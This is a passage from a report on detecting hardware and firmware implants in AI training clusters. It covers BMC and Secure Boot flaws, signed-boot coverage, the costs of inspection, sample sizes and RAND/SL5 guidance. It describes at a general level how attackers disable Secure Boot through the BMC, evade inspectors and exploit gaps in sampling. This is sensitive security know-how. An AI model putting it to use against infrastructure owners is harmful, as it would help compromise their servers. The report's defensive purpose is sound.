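An attacker can turn off a working signature check by changing a setting. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's security team found in AMI's widely used BMC firmware, and for which it wrote nine working exploits. The team also found that the BMC could write directly to the host's SPI flash, and used this to turn off Secure Boot, the UEFI setting that makes the host verify its operating system's loader. AMI has since patched the flaws. Such an attack can leave the host's signed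 code unchanged, but an inspector who compared the settings in the flash with the owner's records would see the difference.

**Flaws in genuine firmware** are the hardest problem for either method. The EDK II flaw is in a networking component, and The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that it can bypass Secure Boot. According to Slashdot, the discoverers planned to keep it secret until January 2027, but AMI published the details and a fix in September 2026. Attackers can therefore study the fix while servers still run the flawed version.

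BMC firmware has similar problems. runZero's *Lights Out* describes critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others.

An external copy of the flash can show exactly which firmware version a server has, so the owner can find machines that missed an update. It can also reveal malicious code that an attacker wrote to the flash by exploiting the flaw. It can't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about, or malicious code that exists only in memory or on a disk.

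### Which parts of an AI server verify their firmware?

NVIDIA's recent GPUs have strong foundations for signed boot. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that each Hopper or Blackwell GPU contains a security processor that starts from unchangeable memory before any other firmware may run. Similarly, on BlueField network cards with signed boot, permanent code on the chip checks the signing key against a hash stored in fuses, and each program then verifies the next. Some cards may not support this, so it is worth running the command NVIDIA provides to check.

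The AST2600, a BMC chip from ASPEED, can also verify its firmware. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* describes a design in which the chip copies the first part of the bootloader into its own internal memory and verifies it there before running it. This should close the check-then-use gap for that part, because the chip does not read it from flash a second time, when an interposer could alter it. But the manufacturer has to enable the feature, and the design allows a jumper, a small removable connector on the board, to control it where "physical attacks are not a concern". An inspector worried about physical attacks should check whether the board has this jumper.

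In NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays, root-of-trust chips sign hashes of the firmware for the BMC, the main processor, the FPGA and the NVSwitches. Each component has two flash stores, and according to NVIDIA's guide the signed hashes cover both, so an implant in a backup copy should also show up. The BMC can pass the hashes to the owner but can't change them unnoticed, because it doesn't have the signing keys. For the GB300 system, NVIDIA also supplies a file of reference measurements. Comparing signed hashes with such a file gives an owner much of what an inspector would learn by reading the flash chips with a clip, without opening a case. The owner still has to trust NVIDIA for the root-of-trust chips, their firmware and the reference measurements.

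NVIDIA's *Security* describes a check that stops unsigned firmware from being written to the DGX B200. Such a check doesn't stop someone from writing to the flash chip with an external programmer, so a buyer should ask which components also verify their firmware at start-up.

| Part | Documented check | What an external copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Chain of checks from permanent code in the GPU | Little, unless the checks are faulty |
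| BlueField cards with signed boot | Chain of checks from permanent code in the card | Little for signed code; it can still reveal changed settings |
| BMCs with an AST2600 | Bootloader, if the manufacturer enables the check | Changes to any later program that the bootloader doesn't verify |
| Supermicro X13SEM-F BMC | Bootloader only, as of September 2025 | Changes to the kernel and other programs |
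| GB200 switch tray | Signed hashes of firmware in both flash stores | Changed settings, and a test of whether the hashes are right |
| DGX B200 | Signature check before firmware is written | Firmware that an attacker wrote directly to a chip |

### Which checks remain when signed boot works?

Suppose every chip that runs firmware verifies all of it at each start, runs the same copy it verified, rejects outdated versions and sends the owner signed hashes. Owners can't safely assume that a server meets this standard, but this hypothetical case shows which checks signatures can replace.

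| Check | Still needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying BIOS and BMC code on every server | No, a sample is enough | Signed hashes allow the same comparison |
| Checking for outdated versions | Yes, but without a clip | Signed hashes identify the version, and newly discovered flaws can make it unsafe |
| Comparing settings and writable areas | Yes | The manufacturer can't sign them, and attestation may cover only some of them |
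| Searching for interposers on flash lines | Rarely | Altered code would fail verification, but unsigned data is still exposed |
| Searching for parts on consoles and debug ports | Rarely | A strong password and a disabled debug port block most of these attacks |
| Searching for memory interposers | Yes, if users rely on encrypted memory | Current processors don't reliably stop them |
| Inspecting power, cooling and other simple circuits | Yes, if sabotage is a concern | These parts can't authenticate themselves |
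| Searching for beacons and microphones | Yes | They need not touch any signed data |
| Analysing chips | Yes, against a state attacker | Signed boot assumes that the chips are genuine |

Without the sample of flash copies, the owner has only the manufacturer's word that signed boot works. An inspector can compare each copy with the hashes the server signed. On a few spare machines, the inspector can also use the programmer to write firmware with one altered byte, and then a genuine but outdated version. If a machine boots either version, the owner can't rely on signed boot for that model and should go back to copying the flash of every server.

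## What would it cost to inspect thousands of servers, and what would it catch?

On plausible assumptions, copying the firmware of every server in a 10,000-server AI cluster would cost about $6 million, or 0.3% of the price of the hardware. This would catch most altered firmware, even if only one server had it. Looking for added hardware costs far more per server, so an owner could afford to do it thoroughly only on a sample. Inspecting a few hundred servers would catch most implants present on one server in 100, but would probably miss an implant on only three of the 10,000.

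### The cost of copying every server's flash

Suppose a technician reads ten chips in each server and spends five minutes on each chip, including fitting the clip and making two copies. For 10,000 servers, this takes about 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, the labour costs about $0.8 million.

Most of the cost of inspection comes from handling such expensive servers. *Nvidia Vera Rubin First Look* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, puts the price of one rack of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's latest AI system, at $3.5 million to $4 million. PC Gamer's *Imagine how big Nvidia's GB200 AI superchip is in person* gives $3 million for a rack of the previous generation, which holds 18 servers. If the new rack also holds 18, each server's share of the price is about $210,000, and 10,000 servers cost about $2.1 billion.

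A server also earns nothing while it is being inspected. GPU rental prices change quickly, so the table below assumes $5 per GPU-hour, or $20 an hour for a server with four GPUs. Spreading the purchase price over four years gives $6 an hour, so $20 may be too high for an owner with spare capacity.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chips | 50 minutes per server | $0.8 million |
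| Handling | Two hours per server to remove, open, close and refit it | $2.0 million |
| Lost GPU time | Six hours out of service per server | $1.2 million |
| Damage | One server in 1,000 ruined | $2.1 million |
| Investigating mismatches | One server in 100, at eight hours each | $0.1 million |
| Equipment | 20 workstations at $5,000 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | | $6.3 million |

All of these figures except the hardware price are guesses, and nobody seems to have published results from an inspection on this scale. An owner could replace most of the guesses with measurements from the first hundred servers.

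The cost estimate depends much more on the guess about handling time than on the guess about how many chips to read. Reading four chips instead of ten would save only $0.5 million, because someone still has to remove and open each server. But if some of the ten chips are under cold plates and handling takes eight hours instead of two, labour costs another $6 million and the risk of damage rises.

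Losing the warranty could cost more than the labour. If the manufacturer refused to cover servers that the owner had opened, and 1% of them failed in the first year, replacing the failed servers would cost $21 million. Before buying servers, an owner should get the manufacturer's written permission to open them.

Twenty technicians would need about eight months to finish the inspection. If the cluster sat idle during that time, it would lose about $34 million in GPU time every week, more than five times the cost of the inspection. The owner therefore has to either inspect servers as they arrive and put each batch to work once it passes, or hire many more technicians.

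Newer hardware is easier to handle. NVIDIA says it cut the server tray's assembly time from hours to one minute by removing the cables, fans and hoses (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*). Hashrate Index says that swapping a tray takes about five minutes. An owner with a few inspected spares could put one in the rack, take the original to a bench, and lose only minutes of GPU time instead of six hours. But neither figure measures how long it takes to lift a cold plate.

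### The cost of a thorough hardware inspection

An AI rack has too many parts for people to check one at a time. According to Hashrate Index, a Vera Rubin rack has 1.3 million components, including about 1,300 chips. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* gives the same number of chips, up from 864 in the previous generation. These chip counts probably leave out many small chips, since an ordinary server motherboard alone has hundreds of active parts. An inspector who spent one second on each component would need 361 hours per rack, or about 100 working years for the 556 racks in a 10,000-server cluster.

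X-ray inspection still takes a lot of labour, because someone has to interpret the images. D'Antoine's team took 950 images per motherboard and analysed each one twice. If taking an image takes ten seconds, the machine needs less than three hours per board. If each analysis takes one minute, the analysts need 32 hours. For 10,000 boards, that comes to almost 160 working years, so buying more X-ray machines would help little unless software did most of the analysis.

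Joe FitzPatrick estimates that a thorough, destructive assessment of a server would cost six or seven figures. At $100,000 per server, assessing 300 servers would cost $30 million and also destroy $63 million worth of hardware. At $1 million per server, the fees alone would be $300 million. The cost per server should fall after the first few, because the analysts would already know what belongs on the board, but nobody would do this to every server.

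On Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick suggests that most owners should spend the money instead on planning their response to a confirmed implant and on writing security requirements for the next hardware they buy. An owner who has not yet asked suppliers how they protect their supply chains will gain little from taking a few motherboards apart.

Wood thinks a detailed investigation of a server without symptoms would probably be inconclusive and cost too much, but recommends that companies building products do random audits with automated cameras, X-rays, and measurements of weight and radio emissions. These audits also find manufacturing faults, which helps pay for the audits.

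Both wrote in 2018, mainly for companies worried by Bloomberg's report. The owner of a large AI cluster, by contrast, has thousands of identical servers, so it can spread the cost of understanding one board over all of them. It may also be protecting something that a government would spend heavily to steal. It should still defend against easier attacks first, such as those on unpatched BMCs.

### How many servers does a sample need?

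The answer depends mostly on how many servers have the implant. Suppose that k of a cluster's N servers have one, that an inspector picks n servers at random, and that the inspection's sensitivity is s. A server with an implant has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and then a chance of s of being caught. It therefore escapes with probability 1 − sn/N. The inspection fails only if all k servers escape, so the chance of finding at least one is about:

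P ≈ 1 − (1 − sn/N)^k

The formula is slightly inexact because an inspector doesn't pick the same server twice. For a cluster of 10,000 servers, it gives these sample sizes for a 95% chance of success:

| Servers with the implant | Perfect inspection (s = 1) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 295 | 590 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 5,200 | Impossible; at most 65% |
| 3 | 6,300 | Impossible; at most 88% | Impossible; at most 27% |
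| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible; at most 50% | Impossible; at most 10% |

"Impossible" means that even inspecting every server would not give a 95% chance.

A small sample is usually enough to detect seeding, so the inspector can examine each sampled server closely. If half the servers in the cluster had the implant, six perfect inspections would almost certainly find one. A sample is likely to miss the interdiction of a few servers, however good the inspection, so the owner needs a check cheap enough to use on every server.

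One missed server could be enough for an attacker. RAND (2024) noted that the weights, or learned parameters, of some leading AI models already took up a terabyte or more. Hashrate Index gives a Vera Rubin rack 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 1.15 terabytes for each of its 18 servers, so a single compromised server could hold most or all of a model of that size. Even if inspectors found no implants in a sample of 300 servers, dozens of the others could still have them.

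The formula is also too optimistic because it treats each inspection as an independent chance to find the implant. Suppose a camera always detects half of all implant designs and never detects the other half. Its average sensitivity is 0.5, but if the attacker uses a design it can't detect, inspecting 10,000 servers is no better than inspecting one. The same is true if the golden board has the implant too. In these cases, a second kind of test helps more than a larger sample.

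An attacker may also know which chips the inspectors read. If inspectors read four of the ten chips that could hold an implant, and the attacker picks one of the ten at random, the sensitivity is at most 0.4. If the attacker knows which four they read and picks another, the sensitivity is zero. Inspectors can reduce this problem by always reading the BIOS and BMC chips and choosing a few others at random on each server.

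How the inspector draws the sample also matters. Suppose the 10,000 servers arrive in 200 shipments of 50, and an attacker alters every server in one shipment. Picking 200 servers at random from the whole cluster gives a 64% chance of including an altered one. Picking one server at random from each shipment also takes 200 inspections, but is certain to include an altered one. If the attacker altered only three servers in the shipment, the chance is about 6% either way. Which servers will be picked has to stay secret until the shipment arrives, or someone could make sure the chosen server is clean.

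### Comparing four inspection programmes

**Imaging every board at the factory** is the cheapest way to look for added parts on every server. Many factories already take the photographs, so the main extra costs are the software and the staff time to check its alarms. Weiss says that visual and electrical inspections often cover only a sample of boards, and that X-rays and electrical tests are too expensive for high-volume production. Weiss works for Cybord, which sells the alternative, but the point about volume is sound. *NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a target that, at 18 servers per rack, would mean one server about every five seconds. People analysing X-rays could not keep up with that rate, but software that needs less than a second per board could.

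False alarms could still make imaging expensive. Suppose each server has five boards with 1,500 parts each, and each alarm takes five minutes to check. If Weiss's false positive rate of 0.5% is per board, 10,000 servers would produce 250 false alarms, which one person could clear in three days. If the rate is per part, the servers would produce 375,000 false alarms, which would cost about $3.1 million to check. A buyer should find out whether the rate is per board or per part before signing a contract.

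Variation between boards is a reason to use more reference boards, as Cybord's software does. In a press release for its inspection product, Cybord (2025) calls comparison with a single golden board "simply impractical" because boards vary so much.

The factory also controls the camera, so a dishonest factory could send photographs of a clean board. The buyer therefore needs its own staff or equipment on site, at least for surprise visits. This would be hard to do everywhere. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin supply chain has more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, so a buyer would probably have to concentrate on those that assemble the motherboards, GPU boards and management cards.

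**Reading the flash of every server at delivery** costs $6.3 million in the model above. It misses an interposer, but it catches altered firmware from seeding or interdiction, provided the golden image is genuine and the inspector reads the right chip.

Most of the cost is in removing and opening the server, so the owner should do other checks while the case is open. Photographing the boards, at five minutes per server, would add less than $0.1 million in labour. If the factory has already photographed the same board, software can match the two images by serial number, and any visible part added during shipping should stand out. This may be the best value of any check for hardware intercepted in transit, though there seems to be no published trial of it on servers.

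Deep inspection of a random sample is the best way to look for a seeded hardware implant. An owner could pay for a full destructive analysis of three servers, then use the results as a reference for non-destructive checks on 300 more. This would cost about $4.8 million, including the three destroyed servers, if each full analysis costs $500,000, each of the other 300 servers takes 40 hours of labour and a week out of service, and an X-ray machine costs $500,000.

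If these checks detect 80% of the implants on the servers inspected, the owner has a 91% chance of catching an implant that is on 100 of the 10,000 servers, but only a 7% chance if it is on three. The 80% figure is a guess.

**Inspection after repairs or alarms** looks for changes made after the servers start running. A repair gives someone a reason to open the case and bring in new parts. If 5% of servers need a repair each year, reading their flash and photographing their boards before they return to service would take about 500 hours and cost $50,000, since the cases are already open.

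An alarm is a good reason to pay for a deeper investigation. Wood suggests hiring a forensics team if a server behaves strangely or sends unexplained traffic. A newly exploited flaw can also count as an alarm. Cyber Security News reports that the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack now includes CVE-2024-54085, which is in a widely used BMC firmware. An owner could start with servers whose BMCs ran the flawed version on a network that an attacker might have reached. Inspecting servers only after an alarm is cheap because it skips those that seem healthy, but it will miss an implant that raises no alarm.

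| Programme | Rough cost for 10,000 servers | What it is best at finding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging every board at the factory | Up to $3.1 million for false alarms, plus software | Visible added parts, even on a few boards | Hidden parts, altered firmware, and anything done after the factory |
| Reading flash on every server at delivery | $6.3 million | Altered firmware, even on one server | Hardware that leaves the flash unchanged |
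| Deep inspection of about 300 servers | $4.8 million | Hidden hardware on at least 1% of servers | Hardware on a few servers |
| Inspection after repairs or alarms | $0.05 million a year, plus any investigations | Changes made during maintenance | Implants that cause no symptoms |

Even the full set of inspections would cost less than 1% of the hardware price, if the owner can avoid delays and keep the warranty. The remaining risk is that an attacker adds a well-hidden part to a few servers during shipping. More spending would reduce this risk only slowly, because an inspector would need to examine most of the cluster in depth.

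The owner can first compare firmware across the whole fleet, which costs almost nothing once the copies exist, and then use the results to choose which servers to include in the deep sample. Where servers have trustworthy signed hashes, the owner could read the flash of only a sample of them and spend the savings on looking for hardware implants.

### Protecting a server after the check

Somebody could add an implant to a server after its inspection, for example while it spends a week in a warehouse. Overhaul's *Building the future of AI with AI hardware security* says that shipments of AI servers are often most exposed while they are waiting, changing hands or standing near their destination. Overhaul sells shipment security and is mainly concerned with losses such as theft, but adding an implant also requires unsupervised access to the server.

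Seals and custody records help keep an earlier inspection valid. The inspector puts a numbered seal across the case, photographs it, and sends the photograph to the destination by a separate route. Everyone who takes charge of the server records the time and the seal's condition. The receiving site can rely on the earlier result if the seal is intact and the record has no gaps. Otherwise, it inspects the server again.

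An intact seal doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with a server, because a skilled attacker may be able to copy or reattach the seal. Recipients evidently didn't notice that the NSA had opened and resealed their boxes. A seal with a random pattern, such as scattered flakes in clear resin, is harder to copy than a printed number, but this only helps if someone compares it with the photograph. Seals on the case are more useful than seals on the box because they can stay in place after installation and show whether anyone has opened the server since.

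The owner can also make interdiction harder. Wood recommends using several suppliers and shipping routes so that an attacker can't easily predict where a particular order will be. Doing the final check as close to installation as possible also helps, because the servers then need protection for less time between the check and installation.

An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, has reasons to inspect servers before they come in. Once a server has handled secret data, sending it to an outside laboratory or returning it to the manufacturer could leak that data. Bringing a flash programmer and a laptop into the site is also a risk, and the site's rules may forbid it. RAND's strictest security level, for example, prohibits connecting external devices to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

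Suspicious network traffic is also less likely to reveal an implant at an air-gapped site, because an implant designed for such a site might only sabotage the work, or wait for someone to collect data by radio. Staff could therefore read the flash, photograph and X-ray the boards, and seal each server in a separate building outside the secure area before it goes in. Replacement parts should go through the same building, or an attacker could use a repair to avoid the check.

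### What does security guidance for AI developers ask for?

RAND's 2024 report describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The third is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, the fourth to stop most operations by leading state agencies, and the fifth to stop those agencies' highest-priority operations. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and staff of leading AI companies.

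At the third level, RAND asks developers to buy hardware from reputable suppliers and to search their premises for unauthorised devices, for example every month. At the fourth, it requires all hardware to undergo source-code auditing and be validated as secure. RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". The fourth-level requirement concerns the hardware's design more than individual units, so a server could meet it and still contain an implant added in transit.

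At its fifth security level, RAND recommends that staff meticulously inspect every device on the isolated network, for example once a week, for drill holes, bugs, replaced cables and unauthorised devices. RAND expects training to take place on that network, so the rule could cover a whole training cluster. Inspecting 10,000 servers a week at ten minutes each would occupy about 42 people full time and cost about $8.7 million a year. Reading ten flash chips on each server every week would take more than 200 people. A weekly inspection could detect an opened case or a strange cable, but it could not replace a flash read or an X-ray.

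RAND presents its levels as rough benchmarks, and its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the third level would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could reach the fifth level in 2024.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It comes closer than RAND to recommending the methods of an outside inspection. Under the draft, developers should physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They should also test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting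 them, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestations and keep the host out of protected memory.

The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, which lists reasons to inspect a part again, including a change in its packaging, its specifications, the factory that makes it or the company that sells it. An owner could use this list to decide which deliveries to sample more heavily.

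However, the draft doesn't specify how large a sample should be, how often to repeat the inspections, or how likely they must be to find an implant. Two developers could both follow it while one inspected three servers and the other 3,000. If ten of 10,000 servers had an implant, the first developer would have a 0.3% chance of sampling at least one of them, and the second a 97% chance. A later version could fix this by stating the smallest attack that the sample must detect, and with what probability.

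Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but caution that these people don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. Their involvement shows that the leading developers are discussing such inspections, but not that they carry them out.

Other guidance deals more with choosing suppliers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments map and then reduce these dependencies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, says that protecting an AI developer's research from highly capable states could require separate, compartmentalised supply chains, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. Such supply chains could make interdiction and seeding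 harder, but the developer would still need to check that they had worked.

According to Eclypsium, which sells firmware scanning, Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a security framework for buying AI technology. The framework must address counterfeit parts and tampering, and it covers hardware and firmware as well as software.

Operators publish very little about their own inspections. According to a NIST workshop summary, cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. Google and Apple have described some of their server security, but no large operator seems to have published how many servers it opens, which chips it reads with an external programmer, or how many boards it X-rays. Without this information, a customer who rents GPUs can't tell whether anyone has physically inspected the servers. The customer could ask the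 operator for the sample size, the method and the number of unexplained differences, none of which would reveal much to an attacker.
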